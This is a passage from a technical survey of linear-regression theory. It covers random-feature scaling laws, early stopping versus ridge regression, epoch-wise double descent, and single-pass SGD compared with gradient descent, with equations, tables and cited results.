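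Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, prove the matching result with both n and m finite, for Gaussian inputs and a single pass of stochastic gradient descent. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess risk in the evenly spread case is of order

$$m^{-(\alpha-1)}+n^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

There is also a variance term that grows with m, but at the step sizes they allow it is always smaller than the other two. They simulated the model and fitted a sum of two power laws to its error:

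| Spectrum | Fitted exponent for m | Predicted | Fitted exponent for n | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| α = 2 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Researchers have fit a similar law to large language models, which motivated this work. Lin and colleagues quote one estimate with exponents of about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. If the width exponent is 0.34, then α = 1.34 and the formula predicts a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to 0.28. They also quote a revised estimate of 0.35 and 0.37, which fits worse. Even a close match between two fitted numbers would be weak evidence that a language model behaves like linear regression on random features.

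Adding random features reduces the error much more slowly when the spectrum decays slowly. For λ_i proportional to $i^{-1}\log^{-c}(i+1)$ with c > 1, the only kind of fixed spectrum in the earlier examples with benign overfitting, Lin and colleagues find that the error from using only m features falls as $1/\log^{c-1}m$. With c = 2, going from a thousand features to a million roughly halves this error. If the coefficients are evenly spread, the long tail that absorbs the noise also contains signal, which a random feature model captures very slowly as m grows.

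In the single-pass law, the width and sample terms are of equal order at m = n^(1/α), and increasing the width further brings little improvement. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) shows that when b < α, training for several passes improves the sample term from $n^{-(b-1)/\alpha}$ to $n^{-(b-1)/b}$ but does not change the width term $m^{-(b-1)}$. Increasing the width therefore continues to help substantially until m is of order n^(1/b). For α = 2, b = 1.5 and a million samples, this raises the useful width from about 1,000 to about 10,000, ignoring constants.

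The latest refinement, *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (Chen, Zhou and Zhou, 2026), lets the batch size vary during training, with a step size that rises, stays level and then decays. For a fixed number of updates, the batch sizes affect only the error from noisy gradients, and the width term is again $m^{-(b-1)}$. No training method can reduce the width term, because it is the error of the best predictor that $m$ random features allow.

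### What "more is better" leaves out

The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement. For α = 2, squared coefficients averaging 1, n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the formula with the best penalty gives a test error of 1.105 for 30 features, 1.064 for 100, 1.052 for 1,000 and 1.050 for infinitely many. Adding features past the interpolation threshold therefore lowers the test error by only about 0.1%. In both scaling laws above, the useful width grows as a power of n with an exponent below 1, so with a fixed amount of label noise and a well-regularised fit, most of the gain comes while the model is still underparameterised.

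Without the penalty, using more features is clearly worse in this example. The minimum-norm fit has a test error of 1.10 with 50 features and 2.00 with infinitely many, because the noise multiplier for this spectrum is 2.

Widening a model also means training it on fewer samples if compute is fixed. Lin, Wu and colleagues measure the compute for a single pass as mn, where m is the number of features and n the number of samples. They find that, for evenly spread coefficients, the best m grows as the 1/(α + 1) power of compute and the best n as the α/(α + 1) power. If α = 2 and compute grows a thousandfold, the best m grows tenfold and the best n a hundredfold. With a large amount of compute, the best model therefore has fewer parameters than samples, even though a wider one would never do worse on the same data with a tuned penalty.

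Ruben and colleagues prove that, when the total number of features is fixed and the penalties are tuned, a single large model always has lower error than an average of K separately trained smaller ones. Averaging divides the variance due to the random choice of features by K, but each smaller model has fewer features. Overparameterised ensembles still come close to the single model's error.

The most serious limitation is that the features here are not learned. In a fully trained network, the vectors $w_j$ change in response to the labels, so the spectrum and the placement of the signal depend on the width and the training. Both proofs that more is better hold the spectrum and placement fixed. Ruben and colleagues cite experiments in which bigger is not always better for ensembles of deep networks that learn their features. The theorem may still partly explain why wide networks do well if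 their features change little during training, but it is at most an analogy for networks that learn their features.

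## In what order does gradient descent fit leading and tail directions?

The error formulas so far describe finished fits. Gradient descent approaches the minimum-norm fit gradually, and for much of training it has fitted the leading directions almost completely and the others only partly. Its speed along each direction depends on the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma=X^TX/n$, whose eigenvalues differ greatly from the population eigenvalues when the tail is wide.

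### The fraction fitted after t steps

Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of $X^T(y-X\theta_t)$ to the coefficients. Write that multiple as η/n, so that η here is n times the step size in the first section. Let $\hat v$ be an eigenvector of $\hat\Sigma$ with eigenvalue s > 0, and let $a_t=\hat v\cdot\theta_t$ and $b=\hat v^TX^Ty/n$. Multiplying the update by $\hat v^T$ gives

$$a_{t+1}=(1-\eta s)\,a_t+\eta b .$$

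Starting from zero, this is a geometric series:

$$a_t=\frac bs\Big[1-(1-\eta s)^t\Big].$$

The minimum-norm solution has coefficient b/s along $\hat v$, so after t steps the fitted coefficient has reached a fraction $1-(1-\eta s)^t$ of its final value. For small steps this fraction is close to $1-e^{-\eta ts}$, which reaches about 63% at ηt = 1/s. The components along different sample eigenvectors evolve independently, and each fraction increases at every step as long as η is below one over the largest sample eigenvalue.

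*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) extends this to step sizes that change during training. The power $(1-\eta s)^t$ then becomes a product of factors $1-\eta_js$, one for each step.

### A tail direction's variance does not set its speed

Tail A has 10,000 directions of variance 0.001, alongside ten leading directions of variance 1, with n = 100. Gradient descent needs an ηt of about 10 to fit the tail, although the inverse of each tail direction's variance is 1,000. This is because the tail part of $XX^T$ is close to 10 times the identity, so dividing by n gives sample eigenvalues near 0.1, whose inverse is 10. The ten leading sample eigenvalues average about 1.1, which is their own variance plus the 0.1 from the tail.

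At ηt = 5, gradient descent has fitted over 99% of a typical leading component, 94% of the slowest leading component, and about 39% of a typical component along the other 90 sample eigenvectors. At ηt = 50, it has also fitted over 99% of a typical component along those 90.

Each of these 90 eigenvectors mixes thousands of tail directions, which together fit the labels about a hundred times as fast as one could alone. Along a single population direction in the tail, the recovered fraction of the true coefficient at first grows by only about 0.001 per unit of ηt, as expected from its variance. It levels off at the learnability, about 0.009, once ηt is well past 10, because almost no training error is left to drive further change.

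A decaying step size can make these times far longer. If the j-th step has size 0.5/j, the first million step sizes add up to only about 7, leaving roughly half of the tail part unfitted.

### Signal first, then noise

Substituting $y=X\theta^*+\varepsilon$ splits the coefficient error along $\hat v$ into two parts:

$$-(1-\eta s)^t\,\hat v\cdot\theta^*\;+\;\Big[1-(1-\eta s)^t\Big]\frac{\hat v^TX^T\varepsilon}{ns}.$$

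The first part is the signal not yet fitted, which shrinks with every step, and the second is fitted noise, which grows.

Unlike the noise, the signal often has a preferred direction. With tail A, suppose the signal lies in the head and has energy σ². Over the 100 training samples, it then contributes about 100σ² to the sum of squared labels, nearly all of it along the ten leading sample eigenvectors. The noise contributes σ² along each of the 100 sample eigenvectors. The part of the labels that gradient descent fits quickly therefore contains about ten times as much signal as noise, and the part it fits slowly is almost pure noise.

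The table shows how the fit changes during training when we approximate the tail part of $XX^T$ as 10 times the identity. The last column gives the mean squared noise remaining in the training residuals, as a share of σ².

| ηt | Leading signal lost | Test error from noise in the head | Test error from noise in the tail | Noise not yet fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.035σ² | 0.0001σ² | 75% |
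| 2 | 5.5% | 0.064σ² | 0.0003σ² | 61% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.086σ² | 0.001σ² | 33% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.088σ² | 0.004σ² | 12% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.088σ² | 0.009σ² | under 0.1% |

After ηt = 5, further training fits almost nothing but noise. This does little harm, because the model fits that noise along tail directions, which barely affect its predictions on new inputs. The excess risk is lowest near ηt = 5, at about 0.101σ², compared with 0.109σ² for the interpolating fit.

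Stopping a little before the end usually helps when the labels are noisy. If gradient descent leaves a small fraction r unfitted along $\hat v$, the expected squared coefficient error there is

$$r^2(\hat v\cdot\theta^*)^2+(1-r)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{ns}.$$

The lost signal is proportional to r², while the reduction in noise is about proportional to r, so the reduction in noise is larger when r is small. Sonthalia and colleagues prove that early stopping helps for many common step-size schedules, whatever the input distribution. Early stopping no longer helps when the explicit ridge penalty is large enough.

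The best stopping time is harder to find. Sonthalia and colleagues discuss a rule from the literature on inverse problems, which stops training when the training error falls to the noise level. They point out that the rule has a different objective from prediction on new inputs, and that the literature behind it mostly concerns underparameterised models. In the example above, the rule would stop near ηt = 0.7, with an excess risk of about 0.30σ², three times the minimum. At the best stopping point, the training error is about a third of the noise variance.

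### Early stopping compared with ridge regression

Early stopping is older than the modern interest in overparameterisation. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace it to work on inverse problems in the 1970s and on neural networks in the 1980s. They compare it with ridge regression, which fits a fraction s/(s + δ/n) of each component. The two fractions are closest overall when δ = n/(ηt). For tail A they are:

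| Stopping time and matching penalty | Leading, gradient descent | Leading, ridge | Others, gradient descent | Others, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ηt = 5, δ = 20 | 99.6% | 85% | 39% | 33% |
| ηt = 50, δ = 2 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 83% |

Gradient descent always fits more than ridge regression with the matching penalty. The difference matters most in the leading directions, where the unfitted fraction falls exponentially in ηt under gradient descent but only as 1/(ηt) under ridge.

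Another way to see this is to ask which penalty would give the same fit along each sample eigenvector. Setting the two fractions equal gives

$$\delta(s)=\frac{ns}{(1-\eta s)^{-t}-1}.$$

At ηt = 5, this is about 0.45 for a typical leading component and 15 for the others. Stopping can therefore suppress noise in the tail with little extra shrinkage in the head, which a single ridge penalty cannot do, so the best stopping time in the example gives a lower excess risk (0.101σ²) than the best ridge penalty (0.105σ²). If the leading signal has energy 10σ² instead, the best ridge penalty is negative, but stopping near ηt = 10 still lowers the excess risk by about 2%.

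How much worse than ridge can early stopping be? Ali and colleagues answer this with two inequalities. For x = ηts ≥ 0,

$$e^{-x}\le\frac1{1+x},\qquad 1-e^{-x}\le1.2985\,\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

The first bounds the signal that gradient descent has missed, and the second bounds the noise it has fitted. Squaring 1.2985 gives 1.6862, so the error of gradient descent with very small steps is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with the matching penalty, at every stopping time. This holds for any θ* if we measure the error in the coefficients or in the predictions at the training inputs.

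For predictions at new inputs, the proof must average over true coefficients with no preferred direction to bound the bias. Σ and $\hat\Sigma$ have different eigenvectors, so the inequality for each sample eigenvector doesn't carry over to a fixed θ*. The variance bound doesn't require this average. With tail B (100 directions of variance 0.1), ridge with δ = 10 has a variance of 0.25σ², so gradient descent stopped at ηt = 10 has at most 0.42σ², compared with 10σ² for the interpolating fit.

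Under the same average, the error at the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.22 times the error at the best ridge penalty. The ratio can't be below 1 because ridge is optimal when the coefficients have no preferred direction. In a simulation with n = 500, p = 1,000 and equal variances, Ali and colleagues found a ratio of 1.0036.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, remove the assumption that the coefficients have no preferred direction. They prove an upper bound for gradient descent in which the effective ridge is, up to constants,

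$$\kappa\approx\frac1{\eta t}+\frac{S_k}{n},$$

where k is the number of leading directions and $S_k$ is the total tail variance. The bias part of the bound is Tsigler and Bartlett's for ridge regression, with n/(ηt) in place of δ. The variance part also matches the one for ridge and is, up to constants,

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(k+\frac1{\kappa^2}\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2\Big).$$

The key lemma shows that gradient descent effectively inverts a matrix lying between two ridge matrices. If $A=XX^T$, this matrix is at least $\frac12\left(A+\frac{n}{\eta t}I\right)$ and at most $A+\frac{2n}{\eta t}I$.

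Their main comparison then says that for every ridge penalty δ ≥ 0, some stopping time gives an excess risk within a constant factor of ridge's, with high probability. The proof considers two cases:

- If the variance bound for ridge is above a fixed fraction of σ², it is enough not to train at all. Predicting zero costs only the signal energy, which the theorem assumes is at most a fixed multiple of σ².
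- Otherwise, stopping at ηt = n/δ makes the upper bound for gradient descent match a known lower bound for ridge.

The theorem also assumes independent, light-tailed coordinates after rescaling and averages over coefficients that are uncorrelated along the eigenvectors, as when their signs are random. The constant depends on the inputs and the signal-to-noise ratio, and may be larger than 1.69. The theorem covers far more problems than the result of Ali and colleagues but is less useful for predicting the error on a particular one.

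Ridge has no such guarantee relative to gradient descent. If λ_i = i^(−2) and the signal energy falls slightly faster than i^(−9), the excess risk of the best ridge fit falls no faster than n^(−4/5), while gradient descent achieves n^(−8/9). Ridge again does worse because of the leading directions, where any penalty large enough to control the noise also removes some of the strong signal.

### Why longer training cannot remove the tail's shrinkage

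As training continues, the early-stopping term 1/(ηt) goes to zero but the tail term S_k/n stays constant, so training for longer can't remove the tail's contribution to shrinkage.

Each gradient step changes the head and tail coefficients together, because the update has the form $X^T\alpha$ with the same vector α for both. Along a typical leading sample eigenvector in tail A, where s = 1.1, the head supplies 1 part of the fit to the labels and the tail supplies 0.1 at every step. Once the model fits the labels exactly, the gradient is zero, and the leading coefficients remain about 9% too small because the tail has fitted the missing part of the leading signal.

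The same paper gives a lower bound on the expected excess risk. For every stopping time and every step size up to one over the largest sample eigenvalue, this risk is at least a constant times Tsigler and Bartlett's expression for the bias of the interpolating fit, plus a noise term. In tail A, that bias corresponds to the 1.1% of leading signal still missing at ηt = 50.

A larger step size might avoid this limit. If $\eta s$ is between 1 and 2, then $(1-\eta s)^t$ is negative after an odd number of steps, so gradient descent temporarily overshoots its final value along that eigenvector. The overshoot could offset some of the tail's shrinkage, as a negative ridge penalty does. Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent with these step sizes is also within a constant factor of ridge with negative penalties.

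### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

If some directions are much faster than others, the test error can fall twice during a single training run. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, analyse linear regression with far more samples than parameters, where sample and population eigenvectors nearly coincide. The excess risk is then close to a sum of separate curves, one for each direction:

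$$\sum_i\left[\lambda_i\theta_i^{*2}(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\Big)^2\right].$$

Each curve is U-shaped, and its minimum comes earlier when λ_i is larger. The paper's numerical example has two features with standard deviations 1 and 0.15 and equal signal energy. With η = 0.05, the time scales are 20 and about 890 steps. The first feature's error passes its minimum and rises before the second feature's error has fallen much.

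The rise is small in this setting. For k fast directions with total signal energy E, the curve rises from its minimum by v²/(E + v), where v = kσ²/n. This is always less than v, and v is much smaller than σ² when k is much smaller than n.

The rise can be far larger when the number of fast directions is close to n. Take n = 100 and σ² = 0.1, with 80 directions of variance 1 and 10 of variance 0.0001, and give each group a signal energy of 1. The general formula for test error, with the unfitted group counted as noise, gives approximately:

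| Stage of training | ηt | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2.1 |
| Fast group partly fitted | about 1 | 1.7 |
| Fast group fully fitted | about 500 | 5.5 |
| Both groups fully fitted | several million | 1.0 |

Until gradient descent fits the slow group, that group's signal acts like label noise and raises the noise variance from 0.1 to 1.1. Fitting 80 directions with 100 samples multiplies this variance by 5, giving 5.5. Fitting the slow group as well raises the multiplier to 10, but only the true noise of 0.1 remains, so the product falls to 1. The model has only 90 parameters for its 100 samples, so this kind of double descent does not require overparameterisation, as Heckel and Yilmaz stress.

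Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, study two such groups when n and p are both large. To get closed formulas, they approximate stopping at time t by a ridge penalty proportional to 1/(ηt). In their main example, the feature scales differ by a factor of 100. Learning speed in their formulas is proportional to the variance, which is the square of the scale, so the fast features are learned 10,000 times faster, although the paper describes them as 100 times faster.

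An explicit penalty adds to the 1/(ηt) term and does not shrink as training continues, so it can permanently keep the slow group from being learned. Pezeshki and colleagues find a similar pattern, though only qualitatively, in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, trained on images with 15% of the labels randomised. With weak weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights), the test error fell twice. Intermediate weight decay gave a single U-shaped curve, and strong weight decay prevented overfitting. They also describe a related model by Stephenson and Lee, in which only the fast features are noisy.

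The exact error over training time can also be computed for general spectra. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* does this by writing the gradient descent filter as a contour integral, which is in effect a combination of ridge fits with complex-valued penalties, so the theory of ridge regression applies. The paper also shows how to construct spectra for which the error falls several times during training.

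Heckel and Yilmaz propose removing the second descent by giving each feature its own step size, so that all the curves reach their minimum at the same time. In their two-feature example, the second step size is about 44 times the first. The error when training stops there is the lowest that any choice of step sizes can give. The best step sizes depend on the unknown signal and noise, so in practice one would have to tune them.

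They tested the idea on two image networks trained with 20% random labels. In a five-layer network, the last layer learned faster than the others, and reducing its step size removed the second descent and lowered the best test error. In ResNet-18, reducing the step size in the later half of the layers also removed the second descent. These experiments support the explanation that the second descent occurs because parts of the model learn at different speeds, although the linear theory doesn't cover such networks.

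### The slowest directions near p = n

The time to finish training depends on the smallest nonzero sample eigenvalue. For inputs of equal variance, this is about $(\sqrt{p/n}-1)^2$, which is 0.0024 at p = 1.1n and 0.17 at p = 2n. The slowest component therefore takes an ηt of about 420 at p = 1.1n and about 6 at p = 2n. Tail B is also close to the interpolation threshold. Its smallest nonzero sample eigenvalue is roughly 0.0003, so the full variance of 10σ² appears only after an ηt of several thousand.

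Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues, in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, bound the excess risk of gradient descent in terms of this eigenvalue. Without label noise, their bound has one term that peaks near p = n:

$$(1-\eta s_{\min})^{2t}\,\|\theta^*-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

It measures how far training is from convergence. Without label noise, the isotropic formula for the converged minimum-norm fit has no peak, so Kuzborskij and colleagues attribute the noiseless peak in their simulations to optimisation alone. Label noise adds a term of order $\sigma^2/(ns_{\min}^2)$ to the bound, and this term peaks at the same point.

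The bound overstates the effect of unfinished training because it uses the slowest direction's rate for every direction. With equal variances, p = n and training started from zero, the average share of signal still unfitted is about $1/\sqrt{2\pi\eta t}$. At ηt = 100 this is 4%, but the bound's first term would still be close to its initial value.

Averaging the noise part of the error over the same sample eigenvalues shows how the usual peak builds up. For p = n and large ηt, the variance is approximately

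$$\sigma^2\big(0.66\sqrt{\eta t}-0.5\big).$$

This is 1.6σ² at ηt = 10 and 6.1σ² at ηt = 100. The peak at p = n is therefore infinite only for the fully converged fit, and is much lower after a moderate training time.

### Two-layer linear networks

The order of learning changes when the model is a product of two layers, $f(x)=a^TWx$, although its predictions are still linear in x. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, analyse such networks with small initial weights, no label noise and one input direction, the spike, that has larger variance than the others. They assume unlimited data when analysing the dynamics.

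The gradient for each layer is proportional to the other layer's weights, so the weights barely change while they are small. They then grow rapidly along Σθ*, the correlation between inputs and labels. In a second phase, they turn from Σθ* towards θ*. In one example, the leading direction has 21 times the variance of the other directions and makes an angle of 73° with θ*. But Σθ* is only 9° from the leading direction, so the network first learns a predictor that relies almost entirely on that direction. The speed of the second phase depends on the variance perpendicular to Σθ*, which is about 1.4 in this example. If the leading direction is parallel or perpendicular to θ*, there is no second phase.

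With limited data and p > n, the network still ends close to the minimum-norm solution if its initial weights are small enough. Watanabe and colleagues derive a final error that agrees with Li and Sonthalia's formula for direct linear regression when the signal is along the spike or perpendicular to it. The second layer changes the path through the leading and tail directions but not the final predictor.

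## How does single-pass stochastic gradient descent treat the tail?

Gradient descent computes every update from all n samples. Single-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the samples one at a time and never returns to any of them:

$$\theta_s=\theta_{s-1}+\eta\,(y_s-x_s\cdot\theta_{s-1})\,x_s,\qquad s=1,\dots,n,\quad\theta_0=0 .$$

Single-pass SGD uses each sample only once, so each new sample is independent of the current coefficients. Averaged over the new sample, a step multiplies the coefficient error along $v_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. The speed of SGD therefore depends on the population eigenvalue, whereas the speed of gradient descent depends on the sample eigenvalues, which a wide tail can raise a great deal.

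The spread around this average matters too. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, track it with a recursion that is exact and simple for Gaussian inputs. If $c_i$ is the mean squared coefficient error along $v_i$ and $R=\sum_i\lambda_ic_i$ is the current excess risk, one step gives

$$c_i\;\to\;(1-2\eta\lambda_i+2\eta^2\lambda_i^2)\,c_i+\eta^2\lambda_i(\sigma^2+R).$$

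The first term is the old error after shrinkage, and the second is new error from the latest sample. R appears beside σ² because a single residual mixes the label noise with the prediction errors from all directions.

Using one sample at a time limits the step size η. The squared length of an input is about tr(Σ), the total variance, so a step much larger than 1/tr(Σ) overshoots the label. The theorem of Zou and colleagues requires η < 1/(3 tr(Σ)) for Gaussian inputs. For gradient descent, the step size only has to be below one over the largest sample eigenvalue, which can allow far larger steps.

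### The cost of noise in the head and the tail

In a direction with large variance, the shrinkage of the coefficient error at each step soon balances the noise added by new samples. The squared error then settles near ησ²/2, which adds ηλ_iσ²/2 to the excess risk, and further samples don't reduce it. Averaging the iterates over N steps lowers this contribution to σ²/N, because their errors stay correlated for about 1/(ηλ_i) steps and the average therefore contains about ηλ_iN/2 independent values.

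In a direction with small variance there is hardly any shrinkage within N steps, so the noise just accumulates. The squared coefficient error reaches about η²λ_iσ²N, and weighting it by λ_i gives (ηλ_i)²Nσ². The two costs are equal at λ_i = 1/(ηN), which is the boundary between head and tail for SGD. With k directions above it,

$$\text{variance}\approx\sigma^2\Big(\frac kN+N\eta^2\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2\Big).$$

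Zou and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, up to constants, for the average of all n iterates, where N = n. Both bounds also have a term in which the signal not yet learned acts as extra noise. Wu and colleagues use the last iterate instead and halve the step size after every n/log n samples, which makes the effective number of steps N = n/log n.

The formula resembles the one for the minimum-norm fit, where fitting noise in the tail adds $\sigma^2n\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2/S_k^2$ to the error. The two agree if η = 1/S_k. When the tail is wide, as in tail A, the total variance is close enough to S_k that SGD with its largest step size fits about as much noise in the tail as the minimum-norm fit does.

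For a power law λ_i = i^(−α) with α > 1, however, S_k shrinks as k grows, so the minimum-norm fit keeps an excess risk of (α − 1)σ² even with unlimited data. The step size of SGD depends on the total variance, which does not shrink. About n^(1/α) directions then lie above the boundary, and the variance falls as n^(−(α−1)/α). Zou and colleagues conclude that if θ* has bounded length, the excess risk of SGD vanishes for every α > 1, without the slowly decaying tail that benign overfitting requires. The excess risk also vanishes under ridge regression with a fixed penalty, and SGD with a constant step size η resembles ridge with a penalty of about 1/η.

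### Exponential and polynomial shrinkage

SGD resembles ridge closely in the tail but poorly in the head. After N steps, SGD leaves a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^N\approx e^{-\eta N\lambda_i}$ of the true coefficient unlearned on average, while ridge leaves κ/(λ_i + κ). If we match the two by setting κ = 1/(ηN), a direction with variance 10κ has 9% of its coefficient unlearned under ridge and 0.005% under SGD.

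Ridge regression balances fitting the data against a penalty that shrinks the head coefficients toward zero. SGD has no such penalty, and each new residual includes all the remaining error in the head, so every step removes the same fraction of that error.

Averaging all the iterates loses this advantage, because the average includes the early iterates, which have large errors. The average is off by about 1/(ηnλ_i), or 10% in the example, and the bias bound has the same form as for ridge. Averaging only the second half of the iterates, or lowering the step size towards the end, restores the exponential rate.

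In the tail, SGD recovers a fraction of only about ηNλ_i of each coefficient.

### SGD against ridge regression

How much can exponential shrinkage be worth? Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, construct a problem where ridge needs almost the square of the number of samples that SGD needs. The signal lies in one direction of variance 1, with energy σ² = 1, and the squared variances of a long flat tail add up to 1. Up to constants, an effective ridge of κ < 1 gives an excess risk of

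$$\kappa^2+\frac1{n\kappa^2}\;\ge\;\frac2{\sqrt n}.$$

Increasing κ reduces how much noise is fitted but loses more signal. SGD can use a step size of η = (log n)/n, which leaves only about 1/n² of the signal energy unfitted and gives a variance of order (log² n)/n.

The opposite case can arise with only two directions. If one has variance 1 and the other carries the signal but has a tiny variance λ_2, ordinary least squares works well once n is well above 2. SGD needs at least about 1/λ_2 samples, because the direction of variance 1 limits its step size and a single pass allows only one step per sample.

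The table gives excess risks for one problem of each kind, and for tail A with its ten leading directions. The signal energy is σ² in every case. The SGD values are for the last iterate with the best constant step size, and come from the Gaussian recursion.

| Problem | Best ridge fit | Best-stopped gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail A, signal in the head, n = 100 | 0.105σ² | 0.101σ² | 0.14σ² |
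| One signal direction of variance 1 and 10⁶ directions of variance 0.001, n = 10,000 | 0.018σ² | 0.011σ² | 0.0023σ² |
| Variances 1 and 0.0001, signal in the second, n = 100 | 0.02σ² | 0.02σ² | 1.0σ² |

In the last row, SGD does no better than predicting zero. On tail A, it does somewhat worse than the other methods because, with ten leading directions and only 100 samples, no step size is both small enough to suppress the noise and large enough to learn all the signal.

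Zou and colleagues also bound how far SGD can fall behind. For Gaussian inputs, and any ridge fit whose excess risk is below σ², tuned SGD matches ridge up to a constant factor if its sample size exceeds that of ridge by a factor of

$$\Big(1+\frac{\text{signal energy}}{\sigma^2}\Big)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n\lambda_{\min(n,p)}}$$

times a logarithm, where n is the sample size of ridge. The second fraction measures how flat the spectrum is over the first n directions. It is 1 if n ≤ p and all variances up to the n-th are equal with nothing beyond, and otherwise larger. For variances falling as 1/i with p of order n, it is only about log n. For variances falling as 1/i² it is of order n, so the guarantee asks for about n² samples and says little of practical use.

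These requirements are for the worst-case placement of the signal. Equal sample sizes are enough when the coefficients have no preferred direction and the variances fall no faster than 1/i. Equal sample sizes are also enough for any spectrum if the signal energy is comparable to σ² and very little of it lies in directions with variance below about tr(Σ)/(n log n).

Zou and colleagues found the same dependence on the signal in simulations with 200 directions, σ² = 1 and variances of 1/i or 1/i². They tuned both SGD and ridge. The number of samples SGD needed was nearly proportional to the number ridge needed when the coefficients were equal, but SGD needed far fewer samples than ridge when the coefficients fell as i^(−10).

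### A tail that holds gradient descent back

Gradient descent also shrinks the leading error exponentially at first, and it can run for as long as necessary. One would expect it to be at least as good as a single pass. Wu and colleagues prove that it is not always, with a sequence of problems in d dimensions, where d ≥ n²:

- The signal lies in one direction of variance n^(−0.9). Its coefficient is n^(0.45), so the signal energy is 1.
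- The other d − 1 directions have variance 1/d each and carry no signal.
- The noise variance is at most 1 and may be zero.

The excess risk of gradient descent is at least of order n^(−0.2) for any stopping time and any step size up to one over the largest sample eigenvalue. For SGD, it is at most of order (log n)/n. At n = 10,000, these expressions are 0.16 and 0.0009.

The tail here has total variance close to 1 and at least about n² effective directions, so fitting noise in it adds at most about σ²/n to the variance of the fit. But the tail also acts as an effective ridge of about 1/n, and the variance of the signal direction, n^(−0.9), is only n^(0.1) times that. The fit therefore leaves a fraction of about n^(−0.1) of the coefficient unlearned, which corresponds to about n^(−0.2) of the signal energy. As with tail A, longer training cannot recover it.

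SGD avoids this because it uses each sample only once. Its tail coefficients also absorb part of every label, but they barely affect predictions on new inputs. The next residual therefore still contains almost all of the signal that the head has yet to fit, and the head coefficients keep improving. The wide tail that makes overfitting benign hinders gradient descent because what the tail absorbs affects predictions almost only on samples already used, which gradient descent revisits and SGD does not.

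However, the orders of magnitude poorly approximate the errors at n = 10,000. By the general formula, the learnability of the signal direction is 0.72, so the converged fit misses about 8% of the signal energy, half the n^(−0.2) estimate. The discrepancy is much larger for SGD, which still misses 76% of the signal energy under the theorem's schedule, where the step starts at about 1/4 and is halved after every n/log n samples. SGD would overtake gradient descent only at about 10³⁰ samples.

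That is mostly a weakness of the schedule. With a constant step size of 1, about 1/tr(Σ), the Gaussian recursion gives an excess risk of about 0.007 at n = 10,000 for any noise variance up to 1, less than a tenth of the 0.08 for gradient descent. So SGD does have an advantage at this sample size, but only with steps larger than the theorem allows.

Label noise does not cause the gap, which remains at σ² = 0. With fewer input dimensions than samples, least squares recovers θ* exactly from noiseless labels, so no method can beat it. In high dimensions, SGD can beat least squares even with noiseless labels, and so can ridge regression with a negative penalty.

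### Spectra on which gradient descent is never much worse

The hard case needs a tail whose total variance is large compared with its individual variances. Wu and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the spectrum. For some constant C and every threshold μ below λ_1,

$$\frac1\mu\sum_{\lambda_i<\mu}\lambda_i\;\le\;C\cdot\#\{i:\lambda_i>\mu\}.$$

If k directions have eigenvalues above μ, the remaining directions can add at most Cμk/n to the effective ridge. When k is much smaller than n, this is far below μ, so the tail barely shrinks the estimated coefficients in the leading directions.

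Power-law spectra with α > 1 meet the condition with C = 1/(α − 1), and exponentially decaying spectra also meet it. The spectrum of the hard case fails it, because when μ is just above 1/d, the left side is about d and the right side is C. Spectra of the form i^(−1) log^(−β) i, which are the fixed spectra that allow benign overfitting, also fail it.

Under this condition, if the signal energy is at most a fixed multiple of σ², some stopping time makes the excess risk of gradient descent at most a constant times that of SGD, for every permitted SGD step size. The proof bounds gradient descent over a number of steps of order n. Its leading error shrinks exponentially, as for SGD, but there is an additional error of order

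$$(\text{signal energy in the head})\cdot\Big(\frac1n\Big[k+\eta t\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\Big]\Big)^2 .$$

The condition keeps the bracket within a constant factor of k. In the hard case, the sum is about 1 and ηt has to be of order n. The bracket is then also of order n, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

The spectrum has to follow the power law, not just stay below it. Wu and colleagues modify the hard case so that λ_i ≤ i^(−α) up to a constant. Gradient descent is again worse than SGD by a power of n when 1 < α < 1.4.

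### Which method is optimal for power laws

For λ_i = i^(−α) with α > 1, suppose the signal energy in direction i falls roughly as i^(−b) with b > 1. Fitting the first k directions costs k/n in noise and misses signal energy of about k^(−(b−1)). The two balance at k = n^(1/b), where both are n^(−(b−1)/b). No method has a better worst-case rate. Wu and colleagues collect the ranges over which each method achieves it, which in this notation are:

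| Signal decay | Ridge | Single-pass SGD | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 < b < α | Optimal | n^(−(b−1)/α) | Optimal |
| α ≤ b ≤ 1 + 2α | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |
| b > 1 + 2α | n^(−2α/(1+2α)) | Optimal | Optimal |

The entries for SGD ignore logarithmic factors, which come from the step-size schedule and disappear with averaging over the later iterates.

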